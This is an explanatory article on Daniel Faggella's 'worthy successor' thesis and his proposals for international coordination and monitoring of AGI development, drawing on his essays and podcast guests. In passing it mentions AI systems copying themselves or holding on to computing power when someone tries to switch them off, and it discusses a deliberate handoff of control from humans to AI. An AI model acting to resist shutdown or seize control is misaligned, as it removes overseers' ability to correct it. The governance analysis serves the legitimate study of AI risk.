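# Daniel Faggella's proposal for international coordination on AGI before a handoff to a worthy successor

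## What Faggella means by a worthy successor

Daniel Faggella is an American entrepreneur and podcaster. He argues that humanity should one day hand the future to a more capable and more valuable form of intelligence, and that governments and AI companies need to coordinate before anyone builds it. He founded and runs Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, a firm that studies how banks, drug makers and retailers use AI. He also hosts The Trajectory, a podcast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. Faggella also uses the term for systems far beyond that level. By October 2026 the podcast had 69 episodes, about half of them in a series called "Worthy Successor", in which he asks scientists and philosophers what kind of posthuman intelligence would deserve to steer the future.

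Faggella keeps the two jobs mostly apart. Koetsier interviewed him for *After AGI with Dan Faggella* soon after a 2024 conference on beneficial AGI in Panama City, and said Faggella had spoken to nearly a thousand AI leaders. Faggella replied that when he talks to the chief information officer of Goldman Sachs, they talk about banking, and that most people deep in corporate AI find posthuman questions either crazy or too unpleasant to look at. He said they would rather picture their children at the family lake house in 25 years. He has a similar complaint about AI developers. Tangermann, in *Perchance to Dream*, reports that Faggella held a symposium on the "posthuman transition" at a $30 million mansion in San Francisco because, in his view, the people at the big labs know that AGI "is likely to end humanity" and don't talk about it.

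### The definition, and whether anyone could test for it

Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes Faggella's description of a worthy successor as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, "ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value". A Wired report on the symposium, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, gives a second version, in which the moral aim of advanced AI is an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly have it, instead of humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". Faggella's invitation said the event was not about "AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity." The notes to his "Worthy Successor" episodes refer listeners to an essay, *A Worthy Successor - The Purpose of AGI*.

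Neither version includes kindness to people, though Faggella hopes for some. He told Koetsier that the best he expects for individual humans is that the successor uploads them into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware and lets them live through a trillion simulated years of bliss, until it finds something more productive to do with the hardware. The view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading intelligence is called successionism, and it has many critics.

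Of these criteria, capability and intelligence come closest to being testable in an AI today. Evaluators routinely compare AI systems with skilled people on set tasks, and a system that lost most of those comparisons would plainly fail. It is harder to establish that a system passes, because the standard is all of humanity, including its laboratories, courts and markets as well as its cleverest individual, and there is no agreed test for measuring a whole species. Joe Carlsmith, a guest of Faggella's who works on AI alignment and moral uncertainty, seems to treat the candidate successor as a whole civilization too. Faggella lists his episode as "A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the 'Successor'".

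Ability to survive is harder to test. Faggella means survival on a cosmic scale. On Sutner's podcast he spoke of an intelligence that could populate galaxies and maybe escape into other dimensions, which nobody can observe in advance. Researchers could observe its small beginnings in a laboratory, such as whether a system copies itself, repairs itself, or holds on to computing power when somebody tries to switch it off. But safety researchers treat those behaviors as warning signs, so a high score would be a reason for alarm long before it was a reason for a handoff, the deliberate transfer of control over the future from humans to a successor.

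Faggella's guests divide along the same line. The economist Robin Hanson's episode is called "A Successor Must be Adaptive". Eörs Szathmáry, a biologist who co-developed the theory of major transitions in evolution, raised nearly the opposite concern in a September 2026 episode. In Faggella's summary, Szathmáry thinks the real danger of advanced AI is evolvability, not superintelligence or consciousness.

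Faggella explains moral value with a ladder. People experience more richness than the amino acids they came from, and he presumes there is as much room above humanity as there is between those two rungs. He calls what increases up the ladder potentia, a term he takes from Spinoza, who used it for a thing's power to exist and act. Conscious experience appears to be a large part of potentia. Faggella lists qualia, the felt qualities of experience, among the things a planet-sized computer would have vastly more of than people do, and he told Koetsier that work on brain-computer interfaces might help ensure that a successor is to some degree conscious.

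There is no accepted test for consciousness. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025), a review of three books on the moral claims of animals and machines, opens with a list of things nobody knows about consciousness, including what it is, which entities have it and how to test for it. Asking a system whether it is conscious does not help. In Faggella's *Susan Schneider* episode, he and Schneider, a philosopher, discuss why a fluent chatbot can convincingly imitate consciousness without being conscious.

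Theory does not settle the matter either. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. If so, today's methods of building AI will probably not produce a conscious machine, though the odds would improve if engineers made their systems more like brains or living things. The philosopher David Pearce went further on the podcast and called digital mind an oxymoron. He thinks animal nervous systems are special because of phenomenal binding, roughly the joining of many separate signals into one experience. If Pearce is right, no amount of scaling on digital hardware will produce a candidate. The cosmologist Martin Rees gave Faggella's *Martin Rees* episode its subtitle, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside", and on Pearce's view digital machines would never meet that condition.

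The second version of the definition brings in wisdom. David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, who was until recently a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, would make wisdom the criterion, ahead of intelligence, sentience and survival. He defines it as the apprehension of normative facts, just as knowledge is the apprehension of descriptive facts. The proposal is clear, but anyone testing for wisdom would already have to know the normative facts.

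The second version also makes human approval the standard. But Faggella often compares humans, relative to a successor, to goldfinches and roly-poly bugs, which for good reason have no say in criminal law or the routing of sewers. If that comparison is apt, it is hard to see what weight human approval should carry.

### The Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix

Faggella presented his other main tool, the Intelligence Trajectory Political Matrix, at the Panama conference. It is a grid for sorting disagreements about AGI. Wood and Chace, who host the London Futurists podcast, heard the talk and had him on in 2024 to discuss it, along with the successor criteria and what he calls the Political Singularity. That is the moment when the general public realizes that the most important political question has become whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers, and if so, under what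 conditions.

The matrix lays out the possible answers, with destinations as columns and ways of getting there as rows. Faggella gave Koetsier the placements of the people named in the table, so Bengio and Yampolskiy might describe themselves differently.

| | 1. Preservation: create nothing beyond humanity | 2. Progression: enhanced humans, with strong AI mostly as a tool | 3. Ascension: intelligence rises past humanity |
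|---|---|---|---|
| **A. Controlled:** very tight national and international rules | A1: Roman Yampolskiy, at the border with A2 | A2 | A3 |
| **B. Collaborative:** treaties, and bodies like the UN and OECD | B1 | B2: Yoshua Bengio; Faggella "for a little while" | B3: Faggella |
| **C. Open:** no regulation, open source all the way | C1 | C2 | C3 |

Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, told Faggella eight or nine years before the Koetsier interview that AI risk was not worth considering, but has since changed his mind. By Faggella's account, Bengio favors openness for technology in general but thinks some AI is too powerful to open-source. He would eventually accept a gradual ascension. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wants controls strict enough that AI never becomes more than a tool. Faggella leans toward B3 on his grid but thinks it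 may make sense to stay in B2 first. He says that none of these labels is permanent, and that he built the grid to get people to explain why they want what they want, rather than shout at each other as accelerationists and "doomers".

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology, published an interview titled *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*. It spends about a quarter of an hour on whether humanity should "eventually" create AGI and another on what a worthy successor is. "Eventually" fits Faggella's position, since he wants ascension but told Koetsier that he is not trying to rush there tomorrow.

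### From the criteria to coordination

Faggella thinks ascension would be very good, but he still wants to wait. His reasoning can be put together from his interviews in four steps, though he does not set it out this way.

Faggella's idea of a worthy successor starts from the claim that a successor could hold far more value than humanity does. He concludes that the "blooming of ascension" would be "the great moral good".

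A successor could be worthless. Faggella does not believe developers can take the first thing that "smells like strong AI", run it on an enormous number of chips and get something that spreads value through the galaxy. A system might outcompete humanity at everything and feel nothing, or use its powers for goals that nobody has reason to care about.

Faggella said on Sutner's podcast that humanity would probably "fade out" not long after AGI arrives, and that people would not have much control over how. This suggests that the mistake would be permanent, since humans with as little political power as goldfinches could not reverse it. That inference depends on the forecast that the successor would become so dominant.

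The last step concerns who builds the successor. In an AGI arms race, states or companies hurry because they fear that a rival will get there first, and the winner is whoever was fastest and most powerful. Faggella wants "some coordination and forethought" to avoid that. The state of testing gives him a stronger argument than the one he makes. A lab can show its investors or government a score on a capability benchmark, but it has no comparable score for moral worth. A developer that stopped to look for worth would fall behind and have no result to show for the delay, and its rivals would know this. Competitors will therefore tend to optimize capability, the half of the definition that they can measure. Faggella first responded to the race by proposing a world body in his essay "We Unite or We Fight".

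Only the first of these steps depends on his view that moral value grows with capability. Without that view, there is little reason to prefer ascension to progression or to plan for a handoff, but the case against racing still holds. According to Faggella, Bengio already accepts that nobody can presume the first system to emerge from an arms race will bring a great flourishing of value, and he opposes racing from B2, with human values still at the core. Yampolskiy gives posthuman value no weight and has, if anything, more reason to want the race stopped.

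The main objection to the first step is that capability and moral value are different things. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel asks what would make a future being matter more than a human, and the answer varies with the theory. If moral standing depends on pleasure and pain, a machine capable of vastly more happiness might deserve much greater weight. If it depends on rational capacities, vastly superior ones might bring superhuman standing, although Schwitzgebel notes that Kant, the best-known defender of this view, did not grade standing by degrees of reason. A third family of views bases standing on flourishing, in activities such as intimate friendship. Raw capability does not determine standing on any of these views. For example, a system that designed spacecraft better than any living engineer but felt nothing would have essentially no moral standing on the pleasure-based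 view.

Faggella needs a reason to think that the capacities that do count will increase along with capability. He points to the progression from amino acids to people, but that is a single lineage of living things in which intelligence and feeling happened to develop together. Biological naturalists doubt that machines would repeat the pattern.

Yampolskiy rejects the ladder for a different reason. He has children, and for him, continuing value means continuing his bloodline and his own consciousness. A being as far above humans as humans are above earthworms would not count, however rich its experience. Faggella calls him a good friend but says flatly that he disagrees. Argument may not change either man's mind, since Yampolskiy could accept every claim about the successor's inner life and still decline to make way for it.

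The word "subsequently" also points to a difficulty in Faggella's own position. He insists that worth is not automatic, which commits him to the weaker claim that greater capability makes greater value possible without guaranteeing it. If moral value simply followed from capability, the winner of an arms race would be the most valuable candidate as well as the most capable, and there would be much less to coordinate about. The weaker claim is more defensible and fits what he told Koetsier, but it means a handoff would have to wait until somebody can tell a valuable successor from an empty one, which nobody can do at present.

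## The first proposal: a world body to steer and monitor AI

In July 2019 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In his essay *The International Governance of AI: We Unite or We Fight*, Faggella saw the investment as the start of an open contest over who should build superintelligence. He predicted that the contest would become an arms race unless humanity made a deliberate effort to prevent one, and proposed a world body to lead that effort.

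Faggella called the essay a formalization of a "clarion call" he had been making since 2013 that humanity should decide together what it wants to turn into, and should get there without "horrendous, competitive, violent conflicts". He gave his first TEDx talk on the theme in 2014, and he says it is why he founded Emerj. A Lifeboat Foundation biography describes it as his life's purpose since the age of 24. The United Nations and INTERPOL asked him to speak about deepfakes, policing and defense, and he hoped to move that conversation toward the posthuman question within a year or two.

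He has continued to advocate global coordination since. The notes to the third episode of his podcast series on AGI governance, The Trajectory's *The Beginning of AGI Global Coordination*, still refer listeners to the essay. London Futurists also billed him as a panelist for a webinar on coordinated global governance, after the US government published its AI Action Plan in 2025.

### The premises

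Faggella starts from psychological egoism, the theory that people always act in their own interest, which he takes from the policy thinker Nayef Al-Rodhan. Faggella calls people amoral, not immoral. On this view, states and companies behave the same way, so an arms race is the default for any new technology, and each competitor wants unchallenged relative power.

The case for coordination needs only a weaker claim than psychological egoism, that governments and firms cannot count on their rivals to hold back. Even a benevolent government might race if it believed a worse one was racing. A parent who runs into a burning building to save a child is a problem for psychological egoism, unless "interest" is defined to include whatever anyone does, in which case the theory predicts nothing.

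The next premise is that war in the age of AGI could end humanity, whether through autonomous, biological or nuclear weapons or through AGI itself. This danger makes the plan urgent and gives even selfish actors a motive to join, because they do not want to be destroyed. Faggella would like a worldwide sense of solidarity, but he would settle for a shared feeling that aggression and distrust risk mutually assured destruction.

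Whether that motive is strong enough depends on what the rivals want most. Suppose two of them can each race or hold back. If both would rather hold back together than win a race, because racing might get everybody killed, each mainly needs assurance that the other is holding back, and an honest inspector may be enough. If each would most like to race while the other holds back, inspection is not enough, because a state that learns its rival is holding back has a reason to race. Somebody then has to penalize racing. Faggella's premise about extinction suggests the first case, and his premise about relative power suggests the second. He does not say which premise is stronger, so it is unclear how much enforcement his world body would need.

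His last premises are that every species either dies out or becomes something else, so the most intelligent beings will not always be human. He sees technological development as a faster form of evolution, and "slowing evolution may be possible, but not stopping it." On this view, nobody can prevent a transition for good, so the world body would guide it.

The premise that our species will someday end is no reason to arrange a succession this century, since mammal species often last a million years or so. The comparison with evolution is also loose, because people can decide not to build a machine but can't agree to stop natural selection. The urgency comes from a separate forecast that both very powerful AI and brain enhancement will become viable around 2040 to 2060.

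### Steering and transparency

Faggella gives the world body two jobs. The first, steering, is to maintain a "map" of possible futures that shows which ones humanity prefers, with support from the public as well as from national leaders. He develops the idea in a companion essay, Emerj's *The SDGs of Strong Artificial Intelligence*, which takes the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as a model, though he says the body need not be the UN. The map would show "constellations" of scenarios that most people, or at least many, consider probably beneficial or probably detrimental. It would have no final destination, and the body would revise it as it learned more.

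His sample futures range from people spending most of their time in virtual reality to a conscious superintelligence that turns whole planets into computers. In another, humanity bans brain augmentation and limits AI so that people as they are now remain the most advanced intelligence for as long as possible. The map includes a future for people who want no successor, although his premises imply that they will lose in the end.

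The body would also steer research. Countries would divide the work so that none had to repeat another's experiments, and the body would guide the most dangerous projects toward ends the international community thought beneficial.

The second job, which Faggella calls transparency, covers making rules as well as monitoring. The body would write the rules for developing and using AI and neurotechnology, and would "detect and deter stockpiling, aggression, and foolhardy development". He expects this to be far more complex than nuclear non-proliferation. Inspectors cannot understand the code on every computer, especially those that are offline, so he would have them watch proxies, meaning outward signs that a certain kind of research is under way. He does not name any, but the huge stocks of specialized chips that leading models require are an obvious candidate. His later guests say more about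 verification.

Steering and monitoring AI may be jobs for separate bodies. A body that plans the world's AI research will want that research to succeed, so it would be poorly placed to stop it. The US Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

### The five steps

Faggella proposes that humanity fill in the map by starting with its most distant goals and working back to what governments should do now. The table lists his steps, with an invented example in the right-hand column.

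| Faggella's step | Illustration |
|---|---|
| 1. Settle ultimate, distant goals and values | A galaxy rich in conscious experience, human or not |
| 2. Sort long-term scenarios, 100 to 200 years ahead | Prefer: enhanced humans and conscious AIs under shared laws. Avoid: one unfeeling system in charge of everything |
| 3. Sort short-term scenarios, 20 to 60 years ahead | Prefer: AI does much of the world's research, and people can still switch it off. Avoid: a state gives its army and economy to a system that nobody can withdraw |
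| 4. Work out the policies and norms needed now to reach the step 3 scenarios | States register the largest training runs, keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions, and pay for research on detecting consciousness |
| 5. Assign roles in shaping step 3 to people, nations and organizations | The US and China report their biggest computing sites, labs admit inspectors, chip makers keep sales records, and scientists develop the tests |

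In the example, each answer constrains the next. Because the goal is experience, rule by an unfeeling system counts as a failure at step 2. Step 3 must therefore still let people withdraw a system whose inner life they are unsure about, so step 4 funds research that might reduce that uncertainty.

A government that believes only human souls matter would reject step 1 outright, but it could accept nearly everything in step 4 for its own reasons. Emerj's companion essay opens by observing that people find it hard to agree on a utopia but relatively easy to agree on what a better world might look like. Faggella starts with the hardest question, but by the essay's reasoning, negotiators should begin with present policies and the futures everybody wants to avoid, and leave questions about the galaxy for later.

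Reversing the order might produce an agreement that doesn't last. Governments that eventually want a successor and governments that never want one could sign the same safety treaty, then disagree once someone offered evidence that a successor was safe to build.

### What the plan leaves out

Neither essay settles who would belong to the world body. Faggella predicts a dispute between the countries and companies that lead in the technology and those that don't, but he does not say who should win. He expects the leaders to want permanent membership, like that of some states at the UN, along with fast development and the most advanced projects on their own soil. He expects the others to want no permanent members, slower development and a share of the projects.

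He does not propose a voting rule either, and only hopes that the process will be "rather democratic, or at least peaceful". The leading powers might refuse to join if every state had an equal vote, but if they had a veto, the US or China could block any rule that constrained it. He proposes a "robust global task force" for enforcement, but does not say what it could do to a government that ignored it. The research group Forethought has since done some of this work, looking at membership and voting structures that might make a US-led AGI coalition viable.

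The plan also lacks a threshold for slowing down. The body is supposed to deter "foolhardy" development, but Faggella doesn't specify an amount of computing power, a dangerous capability or any other measure that would oblige developers to stop. By contrast, Keep the Future Human would have an international agency set a legal limit on computation and raise it only if that were safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees".

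Finally, the essay omits a test for when a handoff may begin. "We Unite or We Fight" does not use the phrase "worthy successor", and none of its five steps includes the successor criteria. A world body that followed the essay exactly could map possible futures, write rules and catch violators, but would still have no way to decide whether a particular system should take over.

In several places, Faggella comes close to asking for development to slow until people understand what would make a successor worthy, which would be a natural way to close both gaps, but he doesn't say it. In the companion essay, he imagines a council of nations ruling out some brain augmentations "at least for now, for the sake of safety", and wants monitoring to keep rogue groups from building strong AI. He doesn't say when "for now" would end, and he applies the phrase to augmentations. The podcast's statement of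 purpose, repeated in the notes to The Trajectory's *Why AGI Demands New Global Coordination*, includes the question of how "we should define and create a worthy successor". This puts defining before creating but doesn't call for a wait between them. In the Koetsier interview, he asked for coordination and forethought and said he was in no rush. A rule against building a successor until the criteria are understood would fit all of these remarks, but it is an inference from them.

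### His own objections

Faggella openly doubts the plan's chances. He writes that agreement on preferable futures is "probably impossible", and that agreement on how to regulate them probably is too. He thinks AI may develop faster than any bureaucracy can handle, and that a global bureaucracy would be slower than a national one. He also calls forecasting the risks of powerful new technologies "essentially impossible". Yet the five steps require agreement at the start and forecasts of up to 200 years, and the world body has to keep its standards current as the technology changes.

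Some of this is less damaging than it sounds. The map does not need unanimity, because Faggella asks only for scenarios that many people find preferable, and it does not need accurate forecasts if the body keeps revising it. Speed is a harder problem, since a body that has to consult the world's population before it revises anything will fall behind. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, argue that only networked and distributed governance can respond to the pace of AI, and that governments should not try to consolidate the work. A network may well be quicker at setting standards, but it is less clear that one could stop a state determined to race, the case that worries Faggella most.

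He also fears that united governance may be impossible without a war first, and that the war might leave no survivors. Chatham House, the London policy institute, reaches a similar but milder conclusion. It says structural barriers make coordinated governance unlikely before a crisis, and a durable system may emerge only in response to one. If so, Faggella's plan might be most useful as a design kept ready for a crisis, but it would need membership and voting rules, which it now lacks.

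Faggella also concedes that an ungoverned race might produce a vastly more capable AI with a much greater ability to survive, learn and populate the galaxy. These abilities are close to the first items in his later definition of a worthy successor, so on capability and survival alone, a race might produce the better candidate. His case against racing therefore has to rest on the danger of war and on moral value, and he admits that it is impossible to tell which paths would lead to more suffering.

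Faggella considers it "literally impossible" for everyone to accept a single moral good or for humanity to learn not to be selfish. He argues that leaders should accept that everyone is selfish, including themselves and their allies, and that no values are universally right. They should then look for an arrangement among states that spreads the gains widely and "hedges directly against selfish motives".

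This test rules out any treaty that depends on good will or leaves a major power better off outside it. It also counts against some of Faggella's own suggestions, such as youth exchanges and universal machine translation, which he hopes will build bonds across borders. Those may be worthwhile, but they don't guard against selfishness, and he concedes that governments could use exchange programs for propaganda and espionage.

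But Faggella specifies what an order must do without supplying one. If, as he assumes, states cooperate only as long as it suits them, a country close to a decisive lead in AGI has the most to gain by leaving, and would leave just when the agreement mattered most. The world body's officials would be selfish too, and Faggella does not say who would watch them. The order would need to impose its penalties and share out its benefits before anyone's lead became decisive.

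### The timetable

How early depends on when powerful AI arrives. Faggella's estimate of 2040 to 2060 left at least two decades to build the institution. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published figures on November 20, 2026 that suggest there may be less time. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

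Neither figure gives a date for superintelligence. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that new ones were needed because most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautioned that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

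Faggella's forecast also does not distinguish between two levels of AI, the "super-powerful" kind and the kind that merely "approaches human-level intelligence", which he expected to overhaul economies. The second has come much sooner than 2040, at least for work done on a computer. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in September that AGI had arrived, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too, though neither gave a definition or a test. Whether the super-powerful kind will also come early is uncertain, so people designing an institution today should not count on having until 2040.

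The five steps would be disrupted if very powerful AI arrived sooner than Faggella planned for. His short-term scenarios begin 20 years ahead, which from 2019 meant 2039, about when he expected the technology to become viable. If very powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s, even the nearest scenarios on the map will begin too late to prepare for it.

He also expected brain enhancement to arrive in the same two decades as AI, and METR's figures are not evidence for or against that. If AI comes first, unenhanced people will have to decide about a successor. Anyone who wanted enhanced humans to lead the way would have to hold AI back until neurotechnology caught up, and the world body would need the rule for slowing down that Faggella never wrote.

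## What his interviews say about making states and labs cooperate, 2024 to 2026

Faggella's 2019 essay did not explain how a world body would get selfish governments to obey it. In November 2024 he began asking other people about this problem in a podcast series called "AGI Governance". The first episode, on The Trajectory, was an interview with Sébastien Krier, a policy strategist at Google DeepMind. In its notes, Faggella listed the series' four standing questions: how important AGI governance is now on a scale of 1 to 10, what it should attempt to do, what it might look like in practice, and what innovators and regulators should do now. A second series, "US-China AGI Relations", followed in 2025 and is about how the two countries could cooperate on AGI and avoid an arms race.

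Faggella does not necessarily endorse the views of the guests he invites. Some want to work with China and others want to slow China down, while Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy would rather halt the race than manage it. He rarely gives a verdict in his episode notes. An exception is Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI. Faggella writes that he once asked the investor Jaan Tallinn who on that body had good ideas about AGI and governance, that Tallinn named Zeng, and that "Jaan was right." For most of the other guests, the best guide to what Faggella would accept is the 2019 essay, which he still links in many of the notes.

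### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the earliest prominent voices on AI risk, compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma in the ninth governance episode of The Trajectory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

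| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If state B waits, state A gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by waiting. Racing is better by 1 either way, and B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had waited. A promise to wait doesn't help, because a state that believed the promise would still gain by racing.

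Now suppose inspectors catch a racing state half the time, and a state that is caught incurs a penalty P. Racing against a rival that waits is then worth 4 − P/2 on average, which is less than the 3 from waiting if P is above 2. Racing against a rival that races is worth 1 − P/2, which is less than the 0 from waiting if P is above 2. Any penalty above 2 therefore makes waiting the better choice, whatever the rival does. In general, the penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection. If inspectors catch only one cheat in ten, the penalty has to exceed 10, far more than the 4 a state gets by racing while its rival waits.

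This assumes that a state that cheats keeps its advantage. If inspectors catch it early enough, its rival can start racing too, and both end up with 1. With an even chance of early detection, a state that cheats can expect 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by waiting, even if there is no penalty. Early detection can therefore partly substitute for enforcement, but only between states that are both already waiting.

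The model leaves out that there are more than two competitors, that they don't start from equal positions, and that companies whose interests differ from their governments' do much of the racing. The table also doesn't show who could impose a penalty on the United States or China.

It also leaves out the chance that the winner loses control of what it builds. The AI in Business Podcast's *Human Compatible AI and AGI Risks* (2025), a re-release of the Russell interview, mentions AI company founders who put the risk of extinction at 20%. At that risk, if a side racing alone counts extinction as 0, no worse than losing, its expected payoff falls from 4 to 3.2 and it still races. If it counts extinction as −5, its expected payoff falls to 2.2, and it would rather wait if its rival also waits. Max Tegmark goes further in *The Hopium Wars*, calling the competition a "suicide race" in which both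 sides lose if either finishes.

From Faggella's standpoint, the table also leaves out the successor, because it lists payoffs only for the two states. A penalty that kept both states waiting would give people time to work out which AI would be worthy, but it would not help them do so.

### Russell's red lines

Inspectors need to know what counts as a violation. Russell wants governments to set enforceable red lines, starting with principles everyone can accept, such as requiring an AI to disclose that it is an AI, and moving on to harder ones. The AI in Business Podcast lists four things his red lines would forbid an AI to do: copy itself, break into other systems, impersonate humans, and improve its own capabilities without human oversight. He wants an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and would put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do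 with nuclear power. Companies would decide how to build their models but would have to show the regulator that the models will not cross the red lines.

The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to prove this about today's large models. Companies object that a safety requirement nobody knows how to meet is unfair. The answer in the interview is that a developer who doesn't know how to avoid killing people should stop. Taken strictly, Russell's rule would halt the most advanced development until somebody found a method of proof.

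He would enforce it through hardware. Anyone can copy software for free and publish it anonymously, but making advanced chips takes hundreds of billions of dollars of equipment and tens of thousands of engineers. Stellar Moments summarizes the idea as chips that would check that a program had the required safety properties before running it, without a central authority. That would make the rule harder to evade, but the chips would still need a proof to check.

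In his essay, Faggella asks a world body to deter "foolhardy development", and that body would need something like Russell's lines to do so. But the two men want the lines for different purposes. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) said he disagreed with those who would replace humans with intelligent machines. His ban on unsupervised self-improvement could be permanent. Faggella would presumably want to lift it one day, because an intelligence that needed human permission for every improvement would hardly control the future.

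According to The AI in Business Podcast, both men think governments will probably not act until something forces them to, perhaps an AI disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. In 2019, Faggella feared it might take a war.

### Verification, and distrust of China

In The Trajectory's *Jeremie and Edouard Harris*, the Canadian brothers, who co-founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, argue that trusting China to keep its word on AGI is dangerous, and they point to continuing espionage in Western labs. They explore tamper-proof chips as a means of verification. Such a chip might record its own use and stop working if opened, so that inspectors could work out whether a data center had trained a bigger model than a treaty allowed.

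A chip of this kind gives evidence only about itself, so inspectors would still have to find older chips and any made in secret. China would also have to trust hardware that its rival had probably designed.

Espionage complicates the argument. A state can steal a finished model instead of developing its own, which makes restraint look foolish to the state it robbed. But governments also use spying to learn what their rivals are doing, and arms control has long relied on satellites and other intelligence to check what inspectors can't see.

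The brothers also say that slowing China's progress may be vital for safe alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, they discuss the dilemma behind this, that the United States could lose the race to China or lose control of the systems it builds to win. Slowing China would give American researchers more time, but this would help alignment only if they spent it on safety rather than on extending their lead. China would also have less reason to sign a treaty with a country trying to hold it back.

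Faggella shares the distrust, since he assumes that every government is selfish, including his own and its allies. But he concludes that a common body should monitor all of them. He seems to air the alternative plan of slowing one competitor in his interviews without endorsing it.

### The UN and overlapping networks

Stephen Ibaraki, interviewed in The Trajectory's *Stephen Ibaraki* (2024), founded AI for Good, an initiative of the UN's telecommunications agency that brings governments, companies and researchers together. Faggella endorses bringing the parties together more plainly than any other mechanism. His essay recommends intergovernmental organizations and conferences as a way toward consensus. A conference can help governments agree on what counts as cheating without giving anyone the power to punish it.

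In The Trajectory's *Dean Xue Lan*, Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues for an adaptive network that is looser than a world body. The UN would set frameworks among nations, while companies, safety institutes and industry associations would handle other layers. Kerry and colleagues also favor a network. It is hard to decide who acts when the layers disagree. Suppose a safety institute finds that a model can help design a virus, but the model meets the industry's code and its home government values the tax revenue. Each layer has then done its job, but no one has stopped the release. Faggella calls for a "robust global task force" in his essay, so Xue's plan is at most part of what Faggella wants.

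Irakli Beridze, who directs the UN's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, explains in The Trajectory's interview *Irakli Beridze* why older treaties are a poor template for AI. Chemical weapons were narrow, outdated and eventually unwanted, whereas AI is general-purpose, improves quickly, and is wanted by everyone. A government loses little by giving up nerve gas, but it may lose medicines and economic growth by giving up advanced AI. The gain from cheating on an AI treaty is therefore larger, so the penalty has to be larger too. Faggella's essay draws a similar contrast with nuclear treaties.

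Even the chemical weapons treaty has struggled to punish violators. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), the organization that enforces it can inspect members and has an elected executive council of 41 states. Syria used chemical weapons anyway and failed to comply with inspections, and the organization suspended some of its rights and privileges. In Perry World House and RAND's collection of commissioned papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors also consider traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI.

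The UN has started on the less demanding parts of Faggella's proposal. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, proposed that a new UN forum produce a roadmap with a common framework for testing frontier models, shared categories of risk and thresholds for disclosure. This resembles Faggella's transparency job. Diplomats are much further from discussing his steering job, which is to choose among posthuman futures.

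American reluctance is the immediate obstacle. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes the Trump administration as aggressively dismissing global governance of AI. He expects China to gain influence in international organizations as a result, though those organizations may matter less. He thinks the United States and China will both have to deal with the hard problems directly.

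### Defense and security views

Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, opened the US-China series. His episode, The Trajectory's *Jack Shanahan*, is subtitled "Avoiding an AI Race While Keeping America Strong". In an interview that CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, shared in March, he also discussed "track 2" talks between the two countries, in which experts and former officials meet unofficially. Each side can learn what the other fears and try out terms before a government commits itself, though nobody in the room can promise anything. Faggella's essay supports such contact. He thought more communication between Americans and Chinese had very little downside apart from spying, and that personal ties might do more good than the spying did harm.

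Mike Brown, a venture investor and former director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, discussed cooperation and competition between the United States and China in The Trajectory interview *Mike Brown*. In his notes, Faggella attributes no specific mechanism to Brown and gives no sign that Brown endorsed his proposal. Brown's earlier work suggests an obstacle to cooperation, since business ties meant to build trust can also leak secrets. He co-wrote a 2018 Pentagon study of how China acquires American technology, including by investing in start-ups.

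Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who helped lead the Pentagon's Project Maven, argues that success in AI competition depends more on what a country adopts than on what it blocks, according to The Trajectory's summary. In his view, the nation that most completely combines people and machines in daily life, industry and government will set the pace for everyone else. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly argues that when good models are cheap and plentiful, the advantage goes to whoever deploys them best.

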